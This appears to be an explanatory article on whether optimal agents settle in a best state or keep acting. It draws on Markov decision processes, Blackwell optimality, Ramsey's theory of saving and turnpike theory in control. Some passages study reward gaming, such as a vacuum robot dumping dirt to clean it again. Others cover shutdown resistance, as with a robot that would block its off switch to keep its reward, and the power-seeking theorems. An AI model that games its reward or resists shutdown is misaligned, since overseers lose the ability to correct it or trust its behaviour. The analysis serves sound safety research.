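# Do optimal agents settle in a best state or keep acting forever?

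## What it means for an agent to settle or to keep acting

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and an optimal agent is one whose choices maximize some measure of success. In the long run, an optimal agent may reach a state it has no reason to leave and stay there. It may also cycle through the same few states forever, work endlessly to protect what it has achieved, or keep putting off stopping. Economists who study saving and engineers who study control have proved theorems about when each of these is best. AI safety researchers took up the question more recently, largely to find out whether a capable machine would let people switch it off.

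A robot's job is to tidy a room. It puts the toys on the shelf, and now the room is tidy. What does it do next?

Whether the robot stops depends on how the designer scores it. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a simpler robot, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares that can sense only the square it is on. If the designer scores it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, it does best by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again until the shift ends.

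Suppose the designer instead awards one point per clean square at each time step, so dumping dirt no longer raises the score. Imagine a machine that sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. As long as clean squares stay clean, no other machine can expect a higher score, so this very simple rule is optimal, and the machine will keep moving between two clean squares for the rest of its 1,000 steps. A machine that cleaned both squares and then stopped would score the same, because moving carries no penalty.

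A penalty of one point per move separates the two machines. On a clean floor, the shuttling machine now nets one point a step while the parked one earns two, and the better machine stops moving as soon as it is certain that both squares are clean. If dirt can come back, though, permanent parking is a mistake again, and the machine should check now and then and clean up any dirt it finds. The two squares are the same in all these cases, and only the scoring and the behavior of the dirt change.

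### The basic terms

The usual mathematical model for such cases is the Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment, as the model represents it. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The model is called "Markov" because earlier history makes no further difference to these probabilities. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, which may be finite or infinite.

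The agent usually maximizes a discounted sum of its rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An agent with γ near 1 is patient. When γ is below 1, even an endless stream of rewards has a finite total. For example, one point per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

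Now shrink the robot's room to four states, Messy, Carrying, Tidy and Off.

- In Messy, the robot can wait, which leaves it in Messy, or pick up the toys, which takes it to Carrying.
- In Carrying, it can put the toys on the shelf, which takes it to Tidy, or drop them, which takes it back to Messy. No action keeps it in Carrying.
- In Tidy, it can wait and remain in Tidy, tip the toys out and return to Messy, or press its own switch and go to Off.
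- In Off, every action leads to Off.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls a state a 1-cycle if at least one action returns the agent to that same state with certainty, and a terminal or absorbing state if every action does. Messy and Tidy are 1-cycles, Off is absorbing, and Carrying is neither. An agent settles when, from some moment on, it stays in one state. A robot that settles in Tidy stays there even though it could leave at any step, while a robot in Off cannot leave.

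The robot starts in Messy with γ = 0.9 and earns 1 point for every step that ends in Tidy and 0 for every other step. It picks up the toys, puts them away and waits. The first three rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and their discounted sum is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71. If it keeps waiting forever, the discounted total is 9. If it instead tips the toys out each time and starts over, it earns a point only every third step, and the total falls to about 3.32.

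If the robot instead earns 1 point each time it puts the toys away, and nothing for the state of the room, the tipping loop is still worth 3.32. Waiting in Tidy is worth only 0.9, the value of the single point earned on the way there, so the optimal robot never settles.

Where an optimal agent settles also depends on how patient it is. Suppose the robot is again rewarded for a tidy room, but loses 2 points for picking up the toys. With γ at 0.9, tidying the room and waiting is worth −2 + 9 = 7, and staying in the mess is worth 0. With γ at 0.5, tidying is worth −2 + 1 = −1, so the optimal robot stays in Messy forever. The break-even point is a γ of two thirds. An optimal agent can therefore settle in a worse state than one it could reach, because the immediate penalty for getting there outweighs the discounted future reward. An average-optimal agent, which maximizes the long-run average reward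 per step, would tidy the room however large the one-time penalty, because a single penalty doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps.

### Four outcomes that "settling" can run together

Someone who says that an agent has "finished" or "come to rest" may have any of these in mind:

1. The world stops changing. The toys stay on the shelf because nothing moves them.
2. The agent stops acting. The robot stands in the corner, whatever happens to the room.
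3. The agent acts to keep the world unchanged. This is maintenance: continued action whose purpose is to keep a good state from being lost.
4. Somebody switches the agent off, or it switches itself off.

An agent that stops acting doesn't necessarily leave the world at rest. One problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is how to keep an office-cleaning robot from disturbing things unrelated to its task. A possible approach is to compare the future under the robot's plan with the future if it acted very passively, such as by standing in place. But, as the paper points out, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. The four-state room reflects this by giving the robot no way to wait in Carrying.

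Whether the world has stopped changing also depends on how the model describes it. Amodei and colleagues mention a spinning fan, which may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. A room with the fan on never comes to rest if the state records the angle of the blades, but it can stay in one state for years if the state records only that the fan is on. Whether an agent settles therefore depends partly on what the model leaves out.

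Maintenance is the easiest outcome to overlook because it can look like rest. A designer who wants a robot to leave things alone might penalize it for the distance between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues warn that this robot would keep acting to resist change from every other source, including ordinary events in the room and the actions of other agents.

Suppose the four-state room also contains a toddler, who has a 20 percent chance of tipping the toys out each time the robot waits in Tidy. As before, the robot earns 1 point per tidy step and loses none for picking up. It maximizes its average reward. If it waits and repairs the damage each time, it averages five tidy steps in every seven, or about 0.71 points per step. Now suppose it can also hold a gate shut, which always keeps the toddler out but carries a penalty of 0.1 points per step. Guarding then earns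 0.9 points per step, so the optimal robot holds the gate forever. If the penalty is 0.4 instead, guarding earns only 0.6, so the optimal robot waits and repairs.

Under these definitions, the robot at the gate has settled, because it stays in Tidy at every step, even though it never stops working. The robot that waits and repairs spends much of its time standing around but never settles. A proof that an optimal agent ends up in a 1-cycle therefore doesn't establish whether the agent stays there by idling or by standing guard.

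Turner and colleagues note that models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, whereas a robot idling in the center of a room is in a 1-cycle and can go back to work. The four-state model also simplifies what happens after shutdown. In a real room, the toddler carries on after somebody switches off the robot, but in the model the robot stays in Off forever and receives zero reward. The designer chose that reward, and could instead keep rewarding the tidy room the robot left behind. Then, if there were no toddler, pressing the switch in Tidy would be worth exactly as much as waiting there.

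An agent that settles in one state won't necessarily let somebody shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design task as building agents that shut down when asked in the relevant circumstances, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. A robot that stays in Tidy, earning 1 point per step, loses all its future reward if somebody turns it off, so its optimal choice is to block the switch if it can do so without a penalty. A robot that keeps acting could have a score under which it complies at once.

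### What the score covers, and what "optimal" means

A utility function, the general name for whatever an agent maximizes, can take several forms. It may be a sum of rewards, one for each step, like the score of the robot in the four-state room. It may depend only on the final state, such as how the room looks at the end. Or it may depend on the whole trajectory, so that a robot could earn full marks for tidying the room exactly once and never touching it again. The choice matters because some tasks cannot be turned into a reward that depends only on the current step, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) explains.

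"Optimal" here describes an ideal agent that always makes the choice with the highest expected score given what it knows, however much computation that takes. Its choices can still turn out badly through bad luck. Real systems get their policies from training, which may stop well short of the best policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, while in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state, and even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They still expect their main conclusions to generalize.

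Thorstad is more skeptical. In his view, the existing arguments that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down need substantial further assumptions, for instance about what else the agent values. An agent may also value respecting human preferences, which can conflict with self-preservation. This seems right, and the vacuum cleaner adds a simpler reason for caution. When moving was free, both the shuttling machine and the parked one were optimal, so even if training worked perfectly, we couldn't use the theory to predict which one it would produce. A theorem about optimal agents identifies the behavior that a score favors, but people have to test a particular trained system to find out whether it behaves that way.

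Whether an ideal agent settles therefore depends on what its utility function scores, how patient it is, whether it can stay in the best state once it gets there, and whether it can be certain that it has met its goal. The robot in the four-state room always knows which state it is in. Suppose it can't see under the bed, and believes there is a 1 percent chance that a toy is still there. Finding the toy would be worth 10 points, and if the toy is there, each look has a 50 percent chance of finding it. The first look is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05 points, and each look that finds nothing cuts the value of the next by about half. If the robot loses a fixed number of points per look, however small, it eventually stops looking. If it loses none, another look always has some value, so it never has a reason to stop.

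## Proofs for worlds with finitely many states

In the easiest kind of world to analyze, there are finitely many states, the agent always knows which state it is in, and each action has one certain result. Mathematicians call such a world deterministic. The four-state room without the toddler is an example. In these worlds we can prove what an optimal agent does in the long run, and the proof is short enough to show exactly where it fails in other worlds.

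### Why every path ends in a loop

Suppose a world has n states and a policy assigns one action to each. After n steps, an agent following the policy has made n + 1 visits, counting its starting state, so it has visited some state more than once. On the second visit to that state, the agent takes the same action as on the first, and that action leads to the same next state. Every later state repeats in the same way, so the agent goes round the same loop forever.

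The path therefore starts with a run-up of states that the agent visits only once, then enters a loop that it repeats forever. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this a "lasso-shaped" run. An agent settles exactly when its loop has one state. A robot that picks up the toys, puts them away and tips them out again has no run-up and a loop of three states. If it waits in Tidy instead, its run-up is Messy and Carrying, and its loop is Tidy alone.

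The argument only works for a policy that depends only on the current state. A robot that tipped the toys out only on prime-numbered steps would never fall into a repeating pattern, but it wouldn't do any better as a result. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, whether the agent discounts its rewards or averages them. For a discounting agent, this is because the future from a given state doesn't depend on how or when the agent got there, so an action that is best on the first visit is still best on the hundredth.

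### Why the agent may as well stay

We also assume that the reward depends only on the state in which a step ends, and that every state is a 1-cycle, so the agent can stay in any state. Then, for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, some optimal path settles.

1. Take an optimal policy that assigns one action to each state. Its path ends in a loop.
2. Let B be a state in the loop with the highest reward, and call that reward R.
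3. Once the agent has reached B, no later step earns more than R. The discounted total from that point is therefore at most R + γR + γ²R + …, which is R/(1 − γ).
4. Change the policy in one place, so that in B the agent stays. It now earns exactly R at every later step, for a total of exactly R/(1 − γ).
5. Nothing before the arrival in B has changed, so the new path is at least as good as the old one. The old one was optimal, so the new one is optimal too, and it settles in B.

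If the loop has two states, A worth a and B worth b, alternating between them from A is worth (a + γb)/(1 − γ²). This is a weighted average of a/(1 − γ), the value of staying in A from the start, and b/(1 − γ), the value of staying in B from the start, with weights 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ), so it can't exceed the larger of the two values. Turner and colleagues call such an alternation "dominated" because no reward function over states makes it strictly better than staying in the better state.

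The proof also shows that every state in the old loop is worth R, because the old path was already optimal and the new one can't be strictly better. So an optimal agent that keeps moving in such a world moves only among equally good states. If no two states have the same reward, every optimal path settles.

By the same comparison, an optimal agent never passes through a better state and then settles in a worse one, because stopping at the better state would have earned more. B is therefore the best state on the agent's path, but it needn't be the best in the world, or even the best within reach, since getting to a better one may take too long.

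Finiteness guarantees that the path contains a best state. If rewards kept rising through infinitely many states, the agent might have no best state to stop in, and possibly no optimal path.

### Where the proof breaks

Everything turns on the agent's staying in B, and in some worlds it can't. Suppose the robot in the four-state room earns 1 point for each step that ends in Carrying and nothing otherwise. No action keeps it in Carrying, so it picks up the toys, drops them and picks them up again, forever. With γ at 0.9 this is worth about 5.26, while every state in which the robot could settle earns nothing. The robot can hold Messy, Tidy and Off without difficulty, but that doesn't help, because the proof needs an action that holds the best state in the loop. (It needs only that one. A robot that earns its points in Tidy settles there even though it can't hold Carrying.)

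Real machines often can't hold a state exactly. If the state includes the charge in a robot's battery, and the charge falls with every step away from the charger, the robot's state there keeps changing until the battery is dead. An optimal robot may then go back and forth between its post and the charger for as long as the model runs.

Rewarding actions causes much the same problem. The robot that earned a point each time it put the toys away did best by tipping them out and starting again. We can make reward depend on the state alone, as the proof requires, by including the last action in the state, but the agent then can't stay in the rewarded state. "Tidy, and the robot has just put the toys away" earns a point, but waiting takes the robot straight to "tidy, and the robot has just waited", which doesn't.

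If the agent can hold every state with certainty, random results along the way don't prevent it from settling. Under a fixed policy, it will with probability 1 end up in some set of states that it never leaves, and it can stop at the best state in that set. This argument fails when chance can move the agent out of the state it is trying to hold.

For example, suppose a climbing robot earns 10 points per step on a ridge and 7 per step in a sheltered hollow, where it can stay indefinitely. On the ridge, each attempt to stay has a 10 percent chance of ending in a fall, and the climb back includes two steps that earn nothing. A visit to the ridge lasts ten steps and earns 100 points on average, so with the climb included the robot averages 100 points per 12 steps, or about 8.3 per step. A robot that maximizes its average reward therefore keeps returning to the ridge, falls infinitely often and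 never settles. If the chance of a fall is above roughly 21 percent, the robot earns more by settling in the hollow.

For worlds that involve chance, Turner and colleagues replace the loop with a recurrent state distribution, which gives the fraction of time the agent spends in each state in the limit of infinitely many steps. The robot spends ten twelfths of its time on the ridge and one twelfth in each of the two states of the climb. An agent that settles spends all of its time in one state.

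Ties, by contrast, leave the proof valid but limit what we can conclude from it. It shows only that some optimal path settles, and other optimal paths may never settle. The shuttling and parked vacuum cleaners tied in this way, and even the smallest penalty or bonus for moving would break the tie.

Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that two different patterns of visits tie in value is zero. But designers tend to give the same number to every state in which the floor is clean, wherever the robot is standing, so ties are probably common in hand-written reward functions.

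### The best loop for an agent that counts only the long run

An average-optimal agent considers only the mean reward per step around the loop, ignoring any rewards collected before entering it. Its problem is therefore to find the reachable loop with the highest mean.

*Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the search for the best loop only needs to cover simple loops, which visit no state twice before closing. Any other loop, such as a figure of eight, breaks up into simple loops, and its mean reward is a weighted average of theirs. At least one of the simple loops therefore has a mean reward at least as high as that of the whole loop.

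There can still be an enormous number of simple loops, but Karp (1978) found a way to compute the best mean without listing them. His method takes a set of points joined by arrows, with a number on each arrow, and finds the lowest mean of any loop. Flipping the signs of the numbers lets it find the highest. Here the arrows stand for steps and the numbers for rewards, so the method also covers rewards for actions. A state that the agent can stay in is a point with an arrow back to itself.

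Suppose the agent can get from any of the n states to any other. (If it can't, Karp's method treats each connected cluster separately.) Pick a starting state, and let D(k, v) be the largest total reward the agent can collect on a walk of exactly k steps that ends in state v. If no such walk exists, D(k, v) is minus infinity. For each v that the agent can reach in exactly n steps, compute

[D(n, v) − D(k, v)] / (n − k)

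for every k from 0 to n − 1, and keep the smallest result. The largest of these results over all v is the highest mean of any loop.

This works because a walk of n steps among n states must contain a loop, for the reason given above. Removing the loop leaves a shorter walk to the same state. The difference between the two walks' totals, divided by the number of steps removed, is the loop's average reward per step. Taking the smallest result avoids comparing the long walk with a short one whose total is needlessly low, which would make the loop look better than it is.

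For example, suppose the state High is worth 10 and the state Low is worth 2. From High the agent must move to Low, and from Low it can return to High or stay. It starts in High. After one step it is in Low with 2 points, and after two steps it is either back in High with 12 or still in Low with 4. The only shorter walk ending in High has no steps, which gives (12 − 0)/2 = 6. The only shorter walk ending in Low has one step, which gives (4 − 2)/1 = 2. The best mean is the larger value, 6, and the average-optimal agent alternates between the two states forever. If it could stay in High, the best mean would be 10 and it would settle there, because the mean of a loop never exceeds the reward of its best state.

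Karp's method takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of arrows, so it is fast, but other standard methods can be very slow. In policy iteration, which dates from 1960, a computer evaluates the current policy, switches every state to whichever action then looks best, and repeats. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, construct deterministic worlds with at most four actions per state where the number of rounds needed to reach the best average from every starting state grows exponentially with the number of states. Changing only the state that offers the largest improvement in each round avoids this exponential growth. So even where a simple loop is provably best, a computer that stops early can end up with a policy that follows a worse loop.

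### When patience changes the answer

With discounting, the steps before the agent settles matter again. Suppose a state worth 5 per step is one step away, and a state worth 8 per step is three steps farther, along a separate route that earns nothing until the agent arrives. The agent can stay in either state forever. Going to the nearer state is worth 5/(1 − γ). Going to the farther one is worth 8γ³/(1 − γ), because its rewards start three steps later. The farther state is better when 8γ³ > 5, which means γ must exceed the cube root of 5/8, about 0.855.

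Both agents settle here, and patience only determines where. In the next case it determines whether.

At the start, the agent chooses permanently between staying in a state worth 7 and alternating between a state worth 10 and a state worth 2, beginning with the 10. Staying is worth 7/(1 − γ), and alternating is worth (10 + 2γ)/(1 − γ²). Multiplying both by 1 − γ² gives 7 + 7γ for staying and 10 + 2γ for alternating, so the agent does better to keep moving forever only if it is impatient enough that γ is below 0.6.

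| Discount factor | Settle at 5 | Travel to 8 | Rest at 7 | Alternate 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 14.7 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 20.5 | 35 | 32.2 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 58.3 | 70 | 62.1 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 776.2 | 700 | 602.0 |

This doesn't contradict the settling proof, because the agent can't stay in the state worth 10. The impatient agent accepts a worse future to get the 10 on the first step.

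Patience can also favor alternating. If the state worth 7 is instead worth 5, and the alternation begins with the 2, then over two steps resting earns 5 + 5γ and alternating earns 2 + 10γ. Alternating is better when γ is above 0.6. An agent this patient never stops moving, because the alternation averages 6 per step and resting earns only 5.

### How patient is patient enough?

Each of these examples has a discount factor above which the best choice no longer changes. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) proved that every finite world has one, even if actions have random results. He wanted to solve the case with no discounting, and approached it as the limit of cases with less and less discounting. A policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 is now called Blackwell-optimal.

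Grand-Clément and Petrik set out a proof that runs roughly as follows. The value of any fixed policy, as a function of γ, is one polynomial divided by another, like the (10 + 2γ)/(1 − γ²) above. Two such functions are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ, because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots. A finite world has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so there are finitely many crossing points, where two different value functions are equal. Between the crossing point closest to 1 and 1 itself, the ranking of the policies doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal at one γ in that range is optimal at all of them.

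Crossing points also divide the whole range of discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains. A policy can stop being optimal as the discount factor γ rises, then become optimal again at a higher value. In one example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent can either take 1 point immediately and finish, or get nothing at first, then gain 6, then lose 8. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. So a very impatient agent takes the single point, a somewhat more patient one chooses the second option, and a still more patient one takes the single point again. They also prove that there is no limit to the number of such reversals, because for any odd number of segments, with any choice of boundaries, there is a world in which the optimal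 policy alternates between two policies from one segment to the next.

Blackwell-optimal policies are always average-optimal, so in a deterministic world they end in a loop with the highest mean reward. The reverse doesn't hold, because in the choice between 5 and 8, an agent that delayed for a million steps before heading for the 8 would still be average-optimal, while a Blackwell-optimal agent would go straight there.

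"Close enough to 1" can mean very close. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a world where the agent's only decision is the one at issue here, whether to stay put for no reward or keep going round a loop whose steps carry various rewards. Going round is better whenever a polynomial in γ is positive, and the polynomial's coefficients are the rewards in order. If the loop has two steps, worth −9 and then 10, the polynomial is −9 + 10γ, so the agent rests when γ is below 0.9 and moves forever when it is above. With rewards of −99 and 100, the switch comes at 0.99.

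Allamigeon and colleagues prove that, even with small whole-number rewards, long loops can push the threshold toward 1 faster than any polynomial in the number of states. A lower γ is enough if the agent only needs to end up in a loop with the highest mean reward. For such an agent in a deterministic world with ten states and whole-number rewards between −10 and 10, their bound guarantees that any γ above about 0.99985 is enough.

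Random transitions can push the threshold much closer to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct worlds in which the gap between the threshold and 1 shrinks exponentially with the number of states. For ten states, rewards no larger than 10 and probabilities in whole percentages, their formula gives a gap of at most about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If each step took one second, an agent that patient would look some 600 billion years ahead. Allamigeon and colleagues built these worlds as a worst case, and most worlds surely have a larger gap. Still, a theorem about average-optimal or "sufficiently patient" agents may not apply to a machine with a discount factor of 0.99, or even 0.999999.

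### Adding up rewards without a discount

Adding up the rewards without a discount doesn't work in most worlds, because the total isn't a finite number. An agent that settles at 5 per step and one that settles at 8 per step both have infinite totals, so we can't use the totals to see which did better. If a loop gives rewards of 1 and then −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever and never converges.

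In a deterministic world, every path ends in a repeating loop, and the sum of its rewards approaches a finite number only if every reward in the loop is zero. The usual way to ensure this for every path is to merge all the places where a path could finish into one absorbing state with zero reward, as *Optimistic Policy Iteration for MDPs with Acyclic Transient State Structure* (2021) does.

Problems with this structure are called stochastic shortest path problems. They are usually stated in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped. Each step has a cost until the agent reaches a destination, where it stays forever at no cost. The agent tries to minimize the expected total cost of getting there. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) uses the term "proper" for policies that reach the destination in a finite expected number of steps.

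*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) points out that discounted problems are a special case of these problems. Suppose that after each step the process jumps to the absorbing state with probability 1 − γ. The agent collects its second reward with probability γ, its third with probability γ², and so on, so its expected total without a discount equals its discounted total in the original world. An agent with γ = 0.9 behaves as if the world lasted ten steps on average. Every policy is proper in this version because the process eventually reaches the absorbing state whatever the agent does.

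A fixed last step also keeps totals finite. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that in such finite-horizon problems a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximizes the undiscounted total. A policy that maximizes the undiscounted total can fail to be Blackwell-optimal, because that total is the same whether the agent collects a prize on the first step or the last. A discount factor just below 1 favors collecting it early.

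When there is no deadline, an optimal agent won't necessarily go to an absorbing state, even if it can reach one. Suppose a robot in a tidy room is three steps from its charging dock. It loses 1 point for each step it takes, and the dock is an absorbing state where it stays forever without losing points. If the robot also loses 1 point per step while waiting in the room, waiting forever loses infinitely many points, so it goes to the dock and loses only 3. If it loses nothing by waiting, the optimal robot stays where it is and never docks.

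The standard theory assumes that the agent can't wait forever at no cost. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) requires at least one proper policy to exist, and requires every policy that isn't proper to have infinite cost from at least one starting state. Under such assumptions, an optimal policy exists and is sure to reach the destination, but only because the designer has made the cost of staying away infinite.

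## Proofs from the economics of saving and from control theory

Quantities such as capital, temperature and speed can take infinitely many values, so the argument that every path in a finite world ends in a loop no longer applies. An agent may also approach a best state without ever reaching it. Economists studied such cases long before AI researchers did.

### Ramsey's nation

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asks how much of its income a nation should save. He assumes that the nation lasts forever and never changes in size or tastes. Its people enjoy what they consume, and whatever they save adds to the nation's capital, which produces more income. Ramsey also subtracts the burden of labor, which we leave out here. He does not discount later enjoyment, and calls discounting it "ethically indefensible".

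Adding up enjoyment over an endless future usually gives an infinite total. To avoid this, Ramsey supposes that there is a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he calls bliss, or B, and adds up how far the nation falls short of it over time. The total shortfall is finite if the nation reaches bliss or approaches it quickly enough. Ramsey considers such a path infinitely better than one that always stays some fixed distance below bliss, because the shortfall on that path is infinite.

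Ramsey gives two possible reasons why enjoyment might stop rising. More capital might add nothing to the nation's income or leisure, which is a limit on what the world can supply. Or people might already be enjoying themselves as much as they conceivably could, which is a limit in the utility function. Enjoyment could also keep rising toward a ceiling without reaching it, and Ramsey calls that ceiling bliss too.

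Saving more brings bliss closer but leaves less to enjoy now. Ramsey's rule for the best compromise is

rate of saving × marginal utility = B − present rate of enjoyment,

where marginal utility is the enjoyment gained by spending one more pound. Ramsey credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with a short argument for it. Suppose the nation should save £z this year and instead saves £1 less. It needs an extra 1/z of a year to get to where it would have been, so its whole approach to bliss starts 1/z of a year late. That costs it (B − present enjoyment)/z. On the best path this loss must equal the marginal utility of the extra pound spent, which gives the rule.

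In Ramsey's illustration of the rule, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admits is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

For example, suppose that consuming at rate c gives enjoyment B − (m − c)²/2, so that m is the consumption that gives bliss. Income is r times capital k. Marginal utility is then m − c and saving is rk − c, so the rule becomes

(rk − c)(m − c) = (m − c)²/2.

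Below bliss we can divide by m − c, which gives c = 2rk − m. Capital therefore grows at rate m − rk. The nation reaches bliss when its capital is m/r, and the gap between its capital and that level shrinks at rate r.

With r at 5% and m at 100, bliss requires capital of 2,000. A nation that starts with 1,500 has an income of 75, of which it consumes 50 and saves 25. The capital gap of 500 falls to 250 after about 14 years and 125 after about 28, but never reaches zero. The total shortfall in utility over all time is 12,500. A nation that instead consumed all 75 would be better off at first, but its utility would fall short of bliss by 312.5 every year, and its accumulated shortfall would pass 12,500 after 40 years.

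Strictly speaking, the saving nation never settles, because its capital changes at every moment. It has no reason to hurry as it nears bliss, since the last few pounds of consumption add almost no enjoyment. If every pound up to m added the same enjoyment and every pound beyond m added none, the nation would do best to save as much as it could until it reached bliss, in a finite time, and then stay there.

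Ramsey also shows that if everybody discounts the future at the same rate, the nation can still stop saving when the return on one more unit of capital equals that rate. Suppose income is 10√k, where k is capital, so the return on a little more capital is 5/√k. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the nation settles with a capital of 10,000 and an income of 1,000. A rate of 10% leaves it poorer, with a capital of 2,500 and an income of 500. If the return is fixed and lower than the discount rate, consumption sinks toward bare subsistence.

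Attanasio (2015), in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, describes how economists rebuilt this model in the 1960s, partly without knowing of Ramsey's paper. The model has since become a standard tool of macroeconomics. It assumes that nothing ever destroys the nation's capital, which matters a great deal for whether the nation can settle. Ramsey considered wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had left out. If they can happen, the nation can lose bliss and may have to keep saving to protect or restore it.

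### The turnpike

Ramsey's nation lives forever, but a person with a fixed lifespan behaves differently. If that lifespan is long, Ramsey finds that the best plan is to save first and spend freely later, which he calls "splashing".

Suppose a family has the same tastes and the same 1,500 of capital as the nation above, but will die out after a known number of years and wants to leave nothing behind. Its best plan brings its capital within 100 of the bliss level in about 32 years. It keeps its capital in that range until about 60 years before the end, then spends down the rest. So its capital is more than 100 away from the bliss level for about 92 years in total, whether the family lasts 200 years or 1,000.

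This is the turnpike property. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, trace the name to the economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors, who compared the fastest path of growth to a toll highway. The highway is worth taking on a long enough trip, "even if this means adding a little mileage at either end", but may not be on a short one.

Control theorists, who study how to steer machines and industrial processes, have since made the idea precise. They call a 1-cycle a steady state. Faulwasser, Korda and colleagues (2015), in *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems*, say that a problem has a turnpike at a steady state if, for every positive distance ε, there is a limit on the time optimal paths spend farther than ε from it. The limit may depend on ε, but it must be the same for every starting point and every length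 of the problem. If there is such a limit even for ε = 0, the turnpike is exact, and over a long enough period the agent settles at the steady state for a while.

There is also a stronger version. For a problem of length T, the exponential turnpike property requires the distance from the steady state at time t to be at most

C(e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))),

where C and ν are positive constants that don't depend on T. The first term shrinks as the agent leaves its starting point behind, and the second grows as the end approaches. The family's capital follows this pattern, with ν equal to the interest rate.

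Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, use a fishery to illustrate three reasons to leave a good steady state. The fish multiply until they reach a maximum density of 5, and the agent chooses how hard to fish. In the first version, the best steady state is a density of 2.75 with a fishing rate of 2.25. Near the end, the agent switches to the maximum rate of 5 because the damage to the stock will come too late to matter. In the second version, the agent leaves the steady state to earn a bonus for the fish that remain at the end. In the third, it has to leave because the final density must be 3 and the best steady state is 3.64.

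All three causes apply only when the problem has a final moment. If the problem has no end and time passes in steps, the same definition implies that the optimal path converges to the turnpike. For any distance ε, the path can be farther than ε away on only finitely many steps, so after the last of them it stays within ε. Faulwasser and Grüne note that in continuous time the path could keep making ever briefer excursions, but a mild smoothness condition rules these out.

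### Why optimal paths stay near the turnpike

To prove that a problem has a turnpike, control theorists often look for a "storage function", S, which assigns a number to every state. We can think of it as a stock that the agent can build up or run down. Let R be the reward per step at the steady state. The problem is strictly dissipative if every step satisfies

reward ≤ R + S(present state) − S(next state) − α(distance),

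where α is zero at the steady state and rises with the distance from it. In words, an agent can do better than the steady state only by running down the stock, and it pays an additional charge for every step away. If S has a lower and an upper limit, the agent can't keep running it down forever.

In the saving example we can find S by hand. The shortfall in consumption, m − c, is the sum of the shortfall in income, m − rk, and the amount saved, rk − c. Squaring and halving gives

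(m − c)²/2 = (m − rk)²/2 + (rk − c)²/2 + (m − rk)(rk − c).

The last term is the rate at which mk − rk²/2 changes, so that expression can serve as S, and the first term on the right is the penalty for being away from the bliss level. Suppose a nation has capital of 1,500 and spends 100 a year. It enjoys bliss, so the left side is zero. On the right, the first two terms are 312.5 each, and the third is −625. The nation maintains its enjoyment by running down S, and its capital will run out in about 28 years.

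The proof that a strictly dissipative problem has a turnpike is short. When the inequality is summed over T steps, the values of S cancel except for the first and the last, which together contribute at most some constant K. If the path spends N steps farther than ε from the steady state, its total reward is at most TR + K − Nα(ε). If the agent can reach the steady state fast enough from any starting point, going straight there and staying would earn at least TR − M, where M is another constant. An optimal path earns at least as much, so N is at most (K + M)/α(ε), which doesn't depend on T.

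Dividing the same sum by T gives an average of at most R + K/T, which approaches R as T grows, so no path can have a higher long-run average than the steady state. This argument holds even without the charge α, as Faulwasser and colleagues point out.

They also prove results in the opposite direction. If optimal paths have a turnpike in both states and actions, the turnpike is the best steady state, and no other way of operating has a better long-run average. If this steady state is also strictly better than every nearby combination of state and action, strict dissipativity holds along the optimal paths.

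Faulwasser and colleagues obtain a weaker result when they assume only that no path beats the steady state on average. The inequality then lacks α and holds only for states that the agent can reach from the steady state and return from. Ties are one reason the result is weaker. When the parked and shuttling vacuum cleaners tied, there could be no penalty for leaving the parked state.

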